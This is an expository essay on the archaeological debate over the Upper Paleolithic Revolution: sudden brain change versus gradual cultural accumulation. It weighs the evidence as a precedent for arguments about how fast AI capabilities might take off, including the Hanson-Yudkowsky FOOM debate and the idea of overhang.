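# The Upper Paleolithic Revolution as a Precedent for Sudden Jumps in Capability

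## The Stone Age record and its use in arguments about AI

The Upper Paleolithic is the last part of the Old Stone Age in Eurasia, from about 50,000 to 11,700 years ago. Near its start, people in Europe and western Asia began to leave behind a much richer set of objects than earlier inhabitants had: long stone blades, tools of bone and ivory, beads, carved figures and eventually painted caves. Some archaeologists call this change the Upper Paleolithic Revolution and think something important happened to humans around that time. Others think the same behavior had been building up for much longer, mainly in Africa, and that the European finds come from a late stage of that process.

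Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up this history because they want to know why humans dominate the planet and chimpanzees, their closest living relatives, do not. Humans may have gained an ability suddenly, or culture may have accumulated on an ability they already had. The two explanations suggest different guesses about how quickly AI systems might overtake people. But the rise of humans took several million years, and the AI writers are often discussing a different part of it than the archaeologists are.

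### A short timeline

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 to 7 million years ago | The ancestors of humans and the ancestors of chimpanzees separate. |
| From about 2.5 million years ago | Human ancestors make stone tools. Over the next two million years or so their brains grow to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. |
| By about 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* appears in Africa, where the Middle Stone Age begins at around the same time. |
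| 50,000 to 40,000 years ago | The Middle Stone Age ends in much of Africa. The Upper Paleolithic begins in Eurasia. |
| 11,700 years ago | The last glacial period ends, and the Upper Paleolithic with it. Farming starts in the Near East soon afterwards. |
| About 250 years ago | Industry takes off in Britain. |

The boundaries between periods are approximate. Scholars set them in the 19th and early 20th centuries based on the shapes of stone tools, which changed at different times in different places. In *The Archaeological Framework of the Upper Paleolithic Revolution* (2007), the Harvard archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef dates the end of the Middle Paleolithic, the Eurasian counterpart of the Middle Stone Age, to either 40,000 or 30,000 years ago.

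On any of these dates, the Upper Paleolithic began after *Homo sapiens* had existed for some 250,000 years, which is most of the species' history so far. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew called the puzzle of this long delay the sapient paradox.

### What changed in Eurasia

Bar-Yosef lists eleven traits of the Upper Paleolithic, starting with stone tools, and warns that not every region has all of them. Middle Paleolithic toolmakers mostly struck flakes from a core. Upper Paleolithic toolmakers systematically produced blades, which are more than twice as long as they are wide, and from about 30,000 years ago they moved on to small bladelets that they shaped into tiny tools. Toolmakers in Africa and Asia had already made some blades between 250,000 and 150,000 years ago, but in western Eurasia blades now became the normal product. Toolmakers in East Asia and Australia largely kept to flakes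 throughout.

Working bone, antler and ivory also became common in the Upper Paleolithic. Earlier people had these materials but seldom worked them. Most early Upper Paleolithic assemblages include beads and pendants made of shell, teeth, ivory and ostrich eggshell, which Bar-Yosef interprets as showing the wearer's identity and group. People now obtained stone and seashells from up to several hundred kilometers away. Middle Paleolithic people in Eurasia had obtained their stone from much closer by, though some African groups of the Middle Stone Age brought it from as far as 60 kilometers away. Upper Paleolithic people also made human and animal figurines, decorated bone and ivory, and, by about 36,000 years ago, made images on cave walls.

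The other six traits get less attention in popular accounts. Hunters acquired spear throwers and, later, bows. People in the north, where food ran short in some seasons, built storage facilities, and those in warmer regions made grinding tools, probably for plants. Hearths became more structured, and camps had separate areas for cooking, butchering, sleeping and rubbish. Burial fits the list less well, because Middle Paleolithic people already buried some of their dead, while archaeologists have found no burials from the early Upper Paleolithic, only a few isolated skulls. Elaborate graves, such as those of the richly decorated people at Sungir in Russia, date mainly from after 25,000 years ago.

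Bar-Yosef calls the change to the Upper Paleolithic a revolution, although several of its traits have earlier examples. He uses "transition" for gradual, continuous change and "revolution" for relatively abrupt change, with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as models. To tell them apart, he compares whole ways of life before and after a given point. Because the Middle Paleolithic lasted far longer than the Upper, he compares only its last 30,000 years. In this comparison, the later period has many inventions in a short time, growing populations and settlement in places where people had not lived before, including the far north and the Americas. He thinks the change from the last Mousterian toolkits (the flake-based kits typical of the Middle Paleolithic) to the first Upper Paleolithic ones took perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 years across northeast Africa and most of Eurasia.

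That figure depends on how archaeologists convert radiocarbon readings into calendar years. They have to convert them because the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied, and in 2007 the conversion was still uncertain for the period between 50,000 and about 40,000 years ago. Bar-Yosef expected the 5,000-year gap between raw readings of 47,000 and 42,000 years to shrink to 1,000 or 2,000 calendar years, which would make the revolution look faster.

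According to Bar-Yosef, the new toolkits came to Europe and western Asia with modern humans, who moved in from the Near East as the Neanderthals disappeared. A cave with Neanderthal tools in one layer and ivory beads in the next may therefore mark the arrival of people who had developed their way of life elsewhere, and the layers don't record how long that took. The spread was slower than the changes at individual sites. In uncalibrated radiocarbon years, Bar-Yosef dates the first Upper Paleolithic industries in the Levant to 47,000 to 45,000 years ago, the migration into Europe to 43,000 to 38,000, and the replacement in the Caucasus to 35,000 to 34,000. He accepts that there was no sudden change in southern Africa.

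### Behavioral modernity

Archaeologists often describe what appeared in these layers as behavioral modernity, the set of behaviors that are supposed to mark people like us, such as using symbols, planning ahead and building up cumulative culture. Cumulative culture is knowledge, such as how to build a kayak, that people pass on and improve over generations until it exceeds what any one of them could have invented alone.

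None of these behaviors fossilizes, so one approach is to start from what all living human groups do, such as trading, decorating their bodies, cooperating in work and controlling fire, and then look for physical traces of it. The usual list of traces has about ten items: burials, fishing, figurative art, pigments and jewelry, bone tools, long-distance transport of materials, blades, hearths, tools made of several parts, and artifact styles that differ by region. It overlaps heavily with Bar-Yosef's list for the Upper Paleolithic, partly because prehistoric archaeology began in western Europe and the finds there became the standard for what modern people do.

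The concept is disputed for this reason and others. A site may lack beads because people did not make them, or because they made them of something that rotted. Even if people made none, that would not prove they were unable to. The archaeologist John Shea, who prefers the term "behavioral variability", adds that crowding or a change in the food supply can alter a toolkit without any change in the minds of its makers. The date when modern behavior first appears is therefore only the latest possible date for the capacity behind it. The two archaeological camps disagree about how much earlier that capacity arose.

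### Three jumps

People who cite human history as a precedent for AI could mean any of at least three periods, which differ enormously in length.

The longest of these transitions, from an ape much like a chimpanzee to a human, took millions of years, and nobody doubts that the brain changed a great deal in that time.

The Upper Paleolithic change took one or two thousand years in some regions, if Bar-Yosef is right, and tens of thousands at most. The people involved already had modern-looking skeletons, but researchers dispute whether their brains changed too. The archaeologist Richard Klein has proposed that a mutation altered the brain, while his critics think the change can be explained without one.

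Farming, cities, writing and industry all arose within roughly the last 10,000 years. Researchers usually explain this jump by food surpluses, denser populations, specialists and records, and rarely by changes in the brain.

Klein, Renfrew and their colleagues argue about the second jump, and Renfrew also about the long wait before the third. The best-known argument on the AI side is mostly about the first. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains have the same main parts as ours. Only a few million years separate the two, yet they differ vastly in what they can do. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Yudkowsky says the human brain is three times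 as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times as large. Yudkowsky also asks Hanson about the two earlier occasions on which something took over the world, by which he means the first self-copying molecules and the human brain, not farming or industry. He says that the brains of people today have the same basic parts as those of the inventors of agriculture.

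Hanson uses a different list, "humans, farming, and industry", and treats the three as sudden increases in the rate of growth, of broadly similar size. He is most comfortable discussing the last two, and says he does not know enough about the first humans to comment. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by a group that studies the future of AI, he says that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view of intelligence.

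Neither man's list has an entry for 50,000 years ago, so the archaeology is less decisive for their argument than it first appears. Yudkowsky could be right about chimpanzees even if Klein is wrong about a late mutation, because the brain had millions of years to change before *Homo sapiens* existed. If Klein is right, the AI writers have overlooked a sharper example than the one they use, in which a small change to an already full-sized brain produced a large change in behavior.

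### Takeoff, FOOM and overhang

In the AI literature, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how long it would last and whether one project would pull ahead of the rest or many would advance together.

*FOOM* is Yudkowsky's word for one extreme, a very fast and local takeoff in which a single AI improves itself far past everything else. An AI good enough at designing AI could improve its own design, which would make it better at making the next improvement. Sotala's summary uses a bond to illustrate the effect of this feedback. If the owner spends the interest every year, total earnings grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly rate and *t* the time. If the owner reinvests it, growth is proportional to the amount already built up, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially, as *e* to the power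 *mt*. Yudkowsky offers this only as a rough analogy. He does not think anyone could calculate the speed of a real takeoff from such an equation, and he allows that a self-improving system might stall.

Human evolution had no loop of this kind, because natural selection built the human brain and the brain did not redesign itself. The Stone Age therefore cannot be a precedent for FOOM in the full sense, but it could be a precedent for a modest change in design that brings a very large gain in ability. In Sotala's account, Yudkowsky uses the human case this way, as a hint that AI could leap ahead even without improving itself, and concedes that the evidence is only suggestive.

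*Overhang* means unused capacity that produces a rapid gain once a missing ingredient is added. Suppose the world already has enough computers to run a million copies of a human-level AI, but nobody has written the program. The day someone writes it, a million copies could be running. In the archaeological version, a population would have had brains as good as ours but gone tens of thousands of years without painting or carving because it lacked something else, perhaps enough neighbors to learn from.

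The two explanations of human dominance are supposed to imply different things about AI. If humans came to dominate because of a sudden gain in the brain, then a few changes to the design of a mind can matter more than a long period of accumulation. AI might then seem unremarkable for years and pull ahead quickly, with little warning and perhaps in one place. If humans came to dominate through culture, with many people sharing and improving what they knew, then AI progress should come from many contributors and spread more widely and gradually.

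The second inference is weaker than the first because of overhang. Culture that builds on an existing ability develops slowly only if the missing ingredient, such as accumulated knowledge, arrives slowly. Early humans had to accumulate their knowledge from nothing, by talking and showing, in small groups that could die out and take what they knew with them. An AI system that could read what people have written would start with access to far more knowledge.

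## The case for a sudden change in the brain: Diamond and Klein

The physiologist Jared Diamond wrote the best-known popular account of a sudden change, first in a 1989 magazine essay called "The Great Leap Forward" and then in a chapter with the same title in *The Third Chimpanzee* (Diamond, 1992). By about 100,000 years ago, some people in Africa had skulls almost like ours, yet they made much the same stone tools as the Neanderthals. Neither group left standardized bone tools, fishhooks, bows or clear examples of art, and their toolkits hardly varied between regions or over tens of thousands of years. Diamond concludes that modern behavior required something more than a large brain and a modern skeleton, and that people lacked it until perhaps 60,000 years ago.

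Diamond proposes that the change was in the throat. Apes can learn hundreds of signs or computer symbols, but Viki, a chimpanzee whom a psychologist and his wife raised almost as a daughter, learned only rough versions of four spoken words. Chimpanzees seem unable to form several common human vowels. Small changes to the larynx, the tongue and their muscles could have let our ancestors make many more sounds, and therefore many more words, without leaving a trace in fossils. Hunters could then have agreed on a plan in seconds, and toolmakers could have worked out a better tool together.

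Diamond does not think the leap followed at once, because people would have needed thousands of years to develop word order, tenses and a large vocabulary. Longer lives probably helped too. Few Neanderthals lived past forty, while some Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, reached sixty. In a society without writing, the oldest people hold much of the knowledge. On Rennell Island in the Pacific, Diamond met only one man who knew which extra wild fruits people could eat in an emergency. The man had learned this as a child, after a cyclone in about 1905.

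In Diamond's account, people were already intelligent enough before the leap and then became much better at sharing ideas, which makes it a case of overhang. Parts of his account now look weak. Sign languages have full grammars, so a limited voice would not by itself have kept people from complex language. Diamond replies that deaf people find alternatives to a spoken language that already exists, but this doesn't explain why the first language had to be spoken. He also thought Neanderthals and Cro-Magnons rarely if ever interbred, and suggested this was because Neanderthals spoke poorly. Geneticists have since found that people outside Africa get roughly 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

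### Klein's genetic change

In a later book, Diamond still favored a change in the voice box but noted that others preferred a change in the organization of the brain. The best known of them, Richard Klein, argues in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (1995) that the modern brain reached its final form only about 50,000 years ago. He bases this on two patterns. Earlier in human evolution, some advances in behavior came at roughly the same time as increases in brain size. Then, until about 50,000 years ago, bodies and behavior both changed slowly, but afterwards behavior changed faster and faster while bodies stayed much the same. A brain better at inventing things would explain this shift.

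The brain had reached roughly its present size more than 150,000 years ago, so any later change must have been in its internal organization. Fossil skulls record very little of that, which Klein admits makes the idea very hard to test. His best guess is that the change allowed rapid speech with distinct sounds and syntax. By 2000 he was calling modern behavior and the spread of modern humans "coproducts of a selectively advantageous genetic mutation", in a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006) reproduces.

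The spread of modern humans is central to Klein's argument. People with modern or nearly modern skeletons lived in Africa and neighboring Israel by 100,000 years ago but went no further for some 40,000 or 50,000 years, and Neanderthals may even have replaced them in Israel around 80,000 years ago. If these early people thought much as Neanderthals did, they had no advantage that would have helped them expand. Even a small advantage could have been enough. Klein cites a population model in which a 1 or 2 percent rise in Neanderthal mortality wipes them out within 1,000 years. The dates he had in 1995 also fit a spread from Africa, with ostrich-eggshell beads in Kenya by 46,000 years ago and modern traits in southeastern Europe at about 43,000 and in western Europe two or three thousand years later.

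Klein's evidence that people had different minds before 50,000 years ago is mostly what is missing from the older sites. Most of the Upper Paleolithic traits are rare or absent there, and he thinks people did not yet fish. He grants that they controlled fire, collected pigments, buried some of their dead and regularly obtained large mammals for food.

The later finds are very different. In *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, Christian Bentz and Ewa Dutkiewicz (2026) analyzed rows of crosses, dots and notches on ivory figures and tools from southwestern Germany. The people who cut them belonged to the Aurignacian, the first Upper Paleolithic culture to spread widely across Europe. Bentz and Dutkiewicz found that the sequences carry about as much information as the earliest proto-cuneiform tablets from Mesopotamia, although they repeat the same sign far more often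 than writing does. So people had conventional signs by 40,000 years ago, though the capacity to invent them could be much older.

### Limpets and population size

Klein also says populations were sparse before 50,000 years ago, and he has measurements to support this claim. Klein and Steele (2013), in *Archaeological shellfish size and later human evolution in Africa*, compared shells from ancient rubbish heaps along the South African coast. Limpets and turban shells, which are a kind of sea snail, can take a decade or more to reach full size. Where many people gather them, few live that long, and the average shell size falls. On the Hawaiian island of Moloka'i, one common limpet species became smaller after Polynesians settled there in about 1200, and larger again after European contact led to a collapse in the human population.

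| Species and measurement | Middle Stone Age medians | Later Stone Age medians |
|---|---|---|
| Goat's eye limpet, length | 69 to 78 mm | 56 to 67 mm |
| Argenville's limpet, length | 68 to 75 mm | 52 to 63 mm |
| Cape turban shell, length of the lid | 37 to 44 mm | 20 to 33 mm |

The Later Stone Age is the African counterpart of the Upper Paleolithic, though it lasted much longer. Shells from the Middle Stone Age, which came before it, are larger, and Klein and Steele infer that fewer people were gathering shellfish then. Water temperature and food supply also affect shell growth, but the same size difference appears on both the warm south coast and the cold west coast, and west-coast tortoises, which live on land, were also larger in the Middle Stone Age.

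The result counts against one rival explanation of early African art. Some researchers think innovations appeared in the Middle Stone Age when populations grew, because more people means more inventors and less chance of losing an invention. But the layers with the most advanced early objects contain some of the largest shells, which suggests that populations were small. Klein and Steele conclude that whatever abilities produced those objects did not help people survive and reproduce.

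I would put less weight on the shells as evidence for a change at 50,000 years ago.

The early samples are mostly 60,000 to 130,000 years old and the later ones less than 12,000, because the sea was lower in between and has since covered most coastal sites from that time. The shells therefore show only that populations grew at some point in a gap of nearly 50,000 years. Klein and Steele predict that if someone finds a site from the gap on a steeper coast, shell size there will drop abruptly near the start of the Later Stone Age. *Shellfishing and human evolution*, a later paper, adds that a few gathering trips a year could have built up the oldest heaps, so the shells might be large partly because people seldom visited the shore.

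A few scattered bands would leave fewer beads than a crowded region would, even if their brains were fully modern. Klein and Steele themselves list climate swings alongside genetic change as possible causes of the later burst of innovation.

### Klein's answers to earlier finds

Archaeologists have reported beads, engraved pigment and bone points from African sites well over 50,000 years old. In 1995 Klein argued that some of the rare early art objects had probably slipped down from younger layers, and that others were accidents of nature or of ordinary work that happened to look like crude art. Lumps of the red mineral hematite are not proof of painting, since people could have used them to treat hides. He would accept as evidence only fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from well-documented layers.

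By that standard, he thought the most serious obstacle was Katanda, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where excavators found carefully shaped barbed points and signs of fishing dated to between 155,000 and 90,000 years ago. If the dates were right, Klein wrote, modern behavior might be as old as modern anatomy, and he would need another explanation for why people stayed in Africa so long. He also asked why larger collections from African sites of apparently the same age had no shaped bone and no signs of fishing.

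By 2013 the emphasis had changed, with Klein and Steele describing the early African objects as possible precursors and stressing that complex toolkits persisted without a break only after 60,000 to 50,000 years ago. They add that Neanderthals also left occasional advanced objects, which most archaeologists don't treat as the start of the Upper Paleolithic. It is fair to object to judging African and Neanderthal objects by different standards. But Klein's demand for large numbers of objects is hard to reconcile with his own shellfish evidence, which suggests that populations were small and so would rarely have left many objects.

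Neanderthals are also a problem for Klein's argument. At the Grotte du Renne in France, excavators found pendants, shaped bone tools and the remains of huts together with teeth that look Neanderthal. Klein suspects that Neanderthals copied these things from their new neighbors, but says he has no compelling answer to why, if they could do so, they did not copy more widely and survive. If Neanderthals could learn to make pendants from others, it is also not obvious that their brains lacked the capacity for modern culture.

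### Tattersall's early capacity

The paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall agrees with Klein that symbolic behavior came late, but thinks the brain was ready for it much earlier. Tattersall (2008), in *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens*, points out that the skeleton of *Homo sapiens* differs from that of its relatives from head to foot. He thinks a single developmental reorganization produced this skeleton between 200,000 and 150,000 years ago and altered the brain at the same time. Just as the ancestors of birds had feathers for millions of years before they flew, people then had a capacity for symbolic thought that they did not use until a cultural invention, most likely language, led them to.

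Tattersall also rejects the pattern Klein starts from, reading the fossils as showing that new tools seldom arrived with new species. Small-brained upright apes probably made the first stone tools, and the tall, long-legged *Homo ergaster* kept using the same simple kind before anyone made a handaxe. If behavior usually lagged behind anatomy, a long delay after *Homo sapiens* appeared is not unusual and does not require a second change in the brain. Klein's mutation would also have had to leave the skeleton unchanged, and its carriers would have had to replace otherwise identical people across the Old World in a very short time.

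In 1995 Klein had already called this kind of theory more circular than his own, because it does not explain why technology or social life changed so suddenly. Tattersall's appeal to language only partly answers this objection, since he does not say why people with the right brains took 100,000 years to invent language. His version does have one large advantage, because people can learn an invention from strangers, while a mutation spreads only through descendants.

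### The genetic tests

Every living population has language, art and cumulative culture. If one mutation made these possible about 50,000 years ago, nearly everyone alive should carry it, and geneticists should be able to find signs of its spread.

The first candidate was a gene called *FOXP2*. In 2001 geneticists traced an inherited speech disorder to a damaged copy of it, and Klein and his co-author Blake Edgar took this as a sign that a single mutation could underlie modern speech. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that damage to a gene can disrupt speech even if the gene isn't what produces it, just as a broken plug will stop a television but doesn't produce the picture. In 2002 a team in Germany compared the human gene with the chimpanzee and mouse versions. Stanford Magazine's *New Evidence Supports Klein* (2002) reported their estimate that the human form arose around 100,000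 years ago. Klein predicted that the last important changes to cognition would be dated to roughly 50,000 years ago.

Later evidence did not support *FOXP2* as the gene behind a sudden change. In 2007 researchers recovered the gene from Neanderthal bones and found the same two changes that distinguish the human protein from the chimpanzee one, so the human form is probably older than the split between humans and Neanderthals. Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues repeated the original analysis with many more genomes, including many more from Africa, in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (2018). The apparent sign of recent selection disappeared, because it had come from the mix of people in the small first sample.

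A more general difficulty applies to any gene. *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, which draws on newly sequenced genomes from 44 Nama people of southern Africa, dates the earliest split among living populations to between 120,000 and 135,000 years ago. A mutation that arose in one group 50,000 years ago would have reached the others only through later interbreeding. This is possible, because the populations never separated completely and a very useful mutation can spread widely through a little interbreeding. But the mutation would have carried a stretch of the surrounding chromosome with it, in what geneticists call a selective sweep. Nearly everyone alive would have inherited that stretch from one person who lived about 50,000 years ago, whereas at most places in the genome the common ancestor of all living people is several times older. A sweep that recent and complete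 should be easy to see in the genomes of living people.

Swapan Mallick and colleagues (2016), in *The Simons Genome Diversity Project*, looked for such places in 300 genomes from 142 populations and found no good candidate. They also found that the ancestors of some living populations had largely separated by 100,000 years ago. Mattias Jakobsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, added genomes from 28 people who lived between about 10,200 and 150 years ago, most of them before much outside ancestry reached the region. Ancient genomes help show which protein changes all humans share. Those changes affected genes involved in kidney function more often than chance would predict. This result doesn't rule out important changes in brain genes, but it provides no evidence of a single late genetic change.

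Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues (2025) used the population splits to date the capacity for language in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*. All human groups have language, and all languages share basic features, so they reason that the capacity must have existed before the first groups separated. This assumes that the capacity did not spread between groups later, as Klein's theory would require. An early origin is still the simpler explanation while no one can find the sweep. But the argument dates only the capacity, so it is compatible with Tattersall's view that people made full use of it much later.

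Klein has since changed the genetic part of his theory. In *Population structure and the evolution of Homo sapiens in Africa* (2019), he suggests that climate change repeatedly broke up and mixed African populations until one happened to combine several existing genes that together improved thinking or communication. Many genes with small effects could spread without any obvious sweep, so the searches so far do not rule this out, though they make the original single mutation unlikely. The new version is also much less useful to anyone who, like Yudkowsky, argues that small changes to a brain can have enormous effects.

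### Brain shape

Skulls provide the best biological evidence for Klein's view. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz (2018) scanned the insides of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls and reconstructed the shape of the brains. The oldest skulls, from about 300,000 years ago, held brains of modern size but longer and lower than ours. The rounder modern shape developed gradually, and fossils came within the present range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. So the brain was still changing long after our species appeared, as Klein had argued with almost no fossil evidence, and the final stage of that change overlaps with his date.

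The overlap is loose, though. The interval is 65,000 years long, partly because few skulls survive from it, and the trend leading up to it began much earlier. A brain's outer shape is also a poor guide to how well it works. Klein himself wrote in 1995 that the very different shape of Neanderthal skulls did not clearly imply a difference in function. A slow change in shape could still have produced a sudden gain in ability if the brain crossed some threshold. But the skulls don't show where such a threshold would lie, and the only reason to date it to 50,000 years ago is the archaeology that the brain change was supposed to explain.

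## The case for older abilities and slower change: McBrearty, Brooks and Renfrew

In *The revolution that wasn't*, published in 2000, the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks challenged the archaeological evidence for the date of 50,000 years ago. They argue that many of the traits on the usual list, including blades, bone tools, long-distance trade and art, appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. Because these traits turn up at sites far apart in space and time, McBrearty and Brooks think people in Africa assembled them gradually and later took them to other regions.

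McBrearty and Brooks say that "a profound Eurocentric bias" made the earliest modern Africans look primitive. If they are right, the revolution is partly a product of where archaeologists dug. Anyone who reads the European layers as the history of the whole species will mistake the arrival of modern humans in Europe for a sudden change in how people behaved.

McBrearty and Brooks agree with Klein that new behavior came with a new kind of human, but they date the change at least 200,000 years earlier. Middle Stone Age tools appear at about the same time as African fossils that some researchers assign to a separate species, *Homo helmei*. If those fossils belong to *Homo sapiens*, then our species and its new toolkit both began 250,000 to 300,000 years ago.

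### The African finds

Archaeologists published most of the best-known early African finds after 2000, which makes them a reasonable test of the argument.

| Approximate age | Site | Finds |
|---|---|---|
| 164,000 years | Pinnacle Point, South Africa | Shellfish remains, pigment, and stone that people had heated so that it would flake better |
| At least 142,000 years | Bizmoune, Morocco | Pierced seashells |
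| 82,000 years | Taforalt, Morocco | Pierced seashells, some with traces of red pigment |
| 78,000 to 71,000 years | Blombos Cave, South Africa | Engraved pigment, shell beads, bone tools and heat-treated stone points |

The Blombos layers are the richest. The pieces of ochre, a red mineral pigment, are engraved with geometric patterns, and some of the bone tools are engraved too. *Techno-Cultural Characterization of the MIS 5 (c. 105 – 90 Ka) Lithic Industries at Blombos Cave* suggests that these innovations partly grew out of older ways of working stone at the same site. The heated stone is stronger evidence of planning than a scratched pebble, because the process has several stages and is difficult to complete by accident. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes heat treatment as one of very few Paleolithic technologies that almost certainly required symbolic planning.

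These finds make it hard to argue that ornaments and complex techniques began 50,000 years ago. Klein can still reply that the early examples are rare and that the practices did not last. The rarity is also a problem for McBrearty and Brooks, because if the build-up was gradual, later sites should regularly have more of these things than earlier ones.

Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African record by region and did not find that pattern. Innovations appear at different times in different places and last for different lengths of time, with long periods of little change. Scerri and Will found no date at which the complete package appears and consider the idea of a package obsolete.

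Some regional contrasts are extreme. *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene* reports that people at Mieso in Ethiopia kept making the older handaxe-based tools for about 60,000 years after Middle Stone Age tools appeared elsewhere in eastern Africa. Much later, according to *Continuity of the Middle Stone Age into the Holocene*, some groups were still making fairly ordinary Middle Stone Age tools after the last glacial period ended. Groups with radically different toolmaking traditions lived in neighboring parts of Africa for thousands of years. It would be absurd to explain this by a difference in their brains, so it is risky to explain similar differences among earlier people that way.

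Scerri and Will think population size and contact between populations mattered most. In their view, Africa's scattered groups took many millennia to reach the "critical mass" at which each generation could reliably build on the last. On this account, a population that crossed the threshold could change quickly without any change in the brain.

### Neanderthals and Sulawesi

If Neanderthals also made art, the capacity for it may be older than our species. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated red markings and a hand stencil in three Spanish caves to more than 64,000 years ago, about 20,000 years before modern humans settled in the region. They measured how much uranium had decayed into thorium in the mineral crusts on top of the paint, which gives a minimum age because the paint must be older than the crust. Critics object that water can wash uranium out of a crust and make it look older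 than it is. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) treats both the age of the markings and the identity of the painters as disputed.

Other Neanderthal evidence is more secure. Neanderthals were processing ochre by 200,000 to 250,000 years ago, though they may have used it for practical purposes, such as glue or insect repellent. *Neandertal Demise* also questions the usual contrast between inventive Africans and Neanderthals who never changed their tools. That contrast relies on two phases of rapid innovation in southern Africa, each supposedly shorter than 10,000 years. Newer dates from the Diepkloof site would make both phases much longer, and comparable in length to phases of Neanderthal toolmaking in Europe. Some researchers also dispute the earlier dates that made the phases look short, but settling the question will take more dating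 work.

Our ancestors and those of the Neanderthals separated between 700,000 and 400,000 years ago. If both lineages used symbols, then either the capacity is at least that old or it evolved twice.

Cave art from the Indonesian island of Sulawesi is a problem for a different part of the traditional story. In 2024 Adhi Agus Oktaviana and colleagues dated a painting of a pig with human-like figures to at least 51,200 years ago, well before the oldest known cave paintings of animals in Europe. In 2026 they reported a hand stencil at least 67,800 years old on Muna, an island off southeastern Sulawesi. They attribute it to *Homo sapiens*, though no skeleton confirms this. If they are right, people were marking cave walls in Indonesia long before the Upper Paleolithic began, and more than 15,000 years before Klein's date for the modern mind. However, a stencil takes much less skill than a painted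 scene, and these dates also come from uranium in mineral crusts.

### Renfrew's sapient paradox

Renfrew is not very impressed by the Upper Paleolithic. In *Commodification and Institution in Group-Oriented and Individualizing Societies* (Renfrew 2001), he imagines a visitor from another planet who would certainly notice the pyramids of Egypt and the cities of Mesopotamia, but would find little of interest from the Upper Paleolithic apart from the painted caves of France and Spain. Yet people had modern bodies and brains long before they built any of these, so in *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (Renfrew 2013) he asks, "what took so long?" A child born today, he writes in *Becoming Human* (Renfrew 2006), would have much the same innate capacities as one born 60,000 years ago.

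Renfrew divides human history into two phases. In the speciation phase, genes and culture changed together and produced our species. In the tectonic phase, named after the Greek word for carpenter, genes mattered much less and people changed their lives through what they learned and built. This phase began when humans spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago, but most of the change came in the last 10,000 years or so.

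Renfrew thinks the trigger was sedentism, or living in one place all year. He gives it more weight than farming because people in the Near East took many of the steps toward settled life before they domesticated plants and animals. Some Native American peoples of the northwest coast also settled and developed complex societies without farming, because wild food was abundant.

People who stay in one place can own things they could not carry, such as houses, fields and stores of grain. They need rules about who may use these things and who inherits them. The philosopher John Searle calls property, marriage and money "institutional facts", because they exist only through shared understanding. Renfrew gives more weight to objects than Searle, who emphasizes the role of language in creating these facts, and argues that people often had to handle a thing before they could have the idea associated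 with it.

One of Renfrew's examples is a set of stone cubes that people in the Indus Valley civilization used as weights. He thinks someone must have felt that an object in one hand balanced an object in the other before people could think of weight as something to measure. They could then make standard weights and agree how much of one good to exchange for another. Coins later made such exchanges even easier. A person born into a society with weights, money and writing can therefore think in ways that an equally intelligent person 60,000 years ago could not.

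By 2006 Renfrew had accepted that this sequence describes western Asia and Europe, and that China and Mesoamerica need their own accounts. More importantly, he does not explain why people settled when they did. The climate warmed from about 12,000 years ago, shortly before the first villages, so perhaps warmth rather than new ideas made settlement possible. But the world was also warm about 125,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed, and archaeologists have found no villages from that time.

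Renfrew's account is often grouped with McBrearty and Brooks's, since neither relies on a late mutation. But they disagree about whether there is a delay to explain. McBrearty and Brooks say the apparent delay between modern bodies and modern behavior comes largely from neglect of the African evidence. Renfrew accepts the delay. He knows about the beads and engraved ochre from Blombos but calls such early signs of mind "meagre".

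McBrearty and Brooks study when people first did certain things, while Renfrew studies when those things transformed human life, so they are partly measuring different things. Early beads are evidence for answering the first question, but they make the second harder. If people at Blombos already had modern minds, a difference in the brain can't explain why the first villages appeared only some 60,000 years later.

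### Too few people to learn from

A shortage of people could explain both the patchy record and the delay. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) built a mathematical model in which a group can gain or lose skills while its members' brains stay the same. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

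In each generation, average skill changes by

−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *a* is how far the most common result falls short of the person copied, *b* is how widely the results vary, and ln *N* is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided curve Henrich uses for the results, which has a long tail of unusually good ones.

In a group of *N* people whose skills follow this curve, the best person is on average *b* ln *N* above the group's average. Learners who copy that person fall short of that person's skill by *a* − 0.577*b* on average, because the lucky results make up for some of the errors. Average skill rises if *b* ln *N* is larger than *a* − 0.577*b*, which requires *N* to be greater than *e* to the power (*a*/*b* − 0.577).

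Skill grows only with more than about 83 learners if *a*/*b* is 5, and only with more than about 616 if it is 7. Harder skills therefore need far more people, and a fall in population affects them first. A skill with a ratio of 8 would improve among 4,000 learners and decline among 1,000, while one with a ratio of 5 would improve in both groups. Since *N* counts everyone who learns from the same pool of people, losing contact with neighbors has the same effect as losing population.

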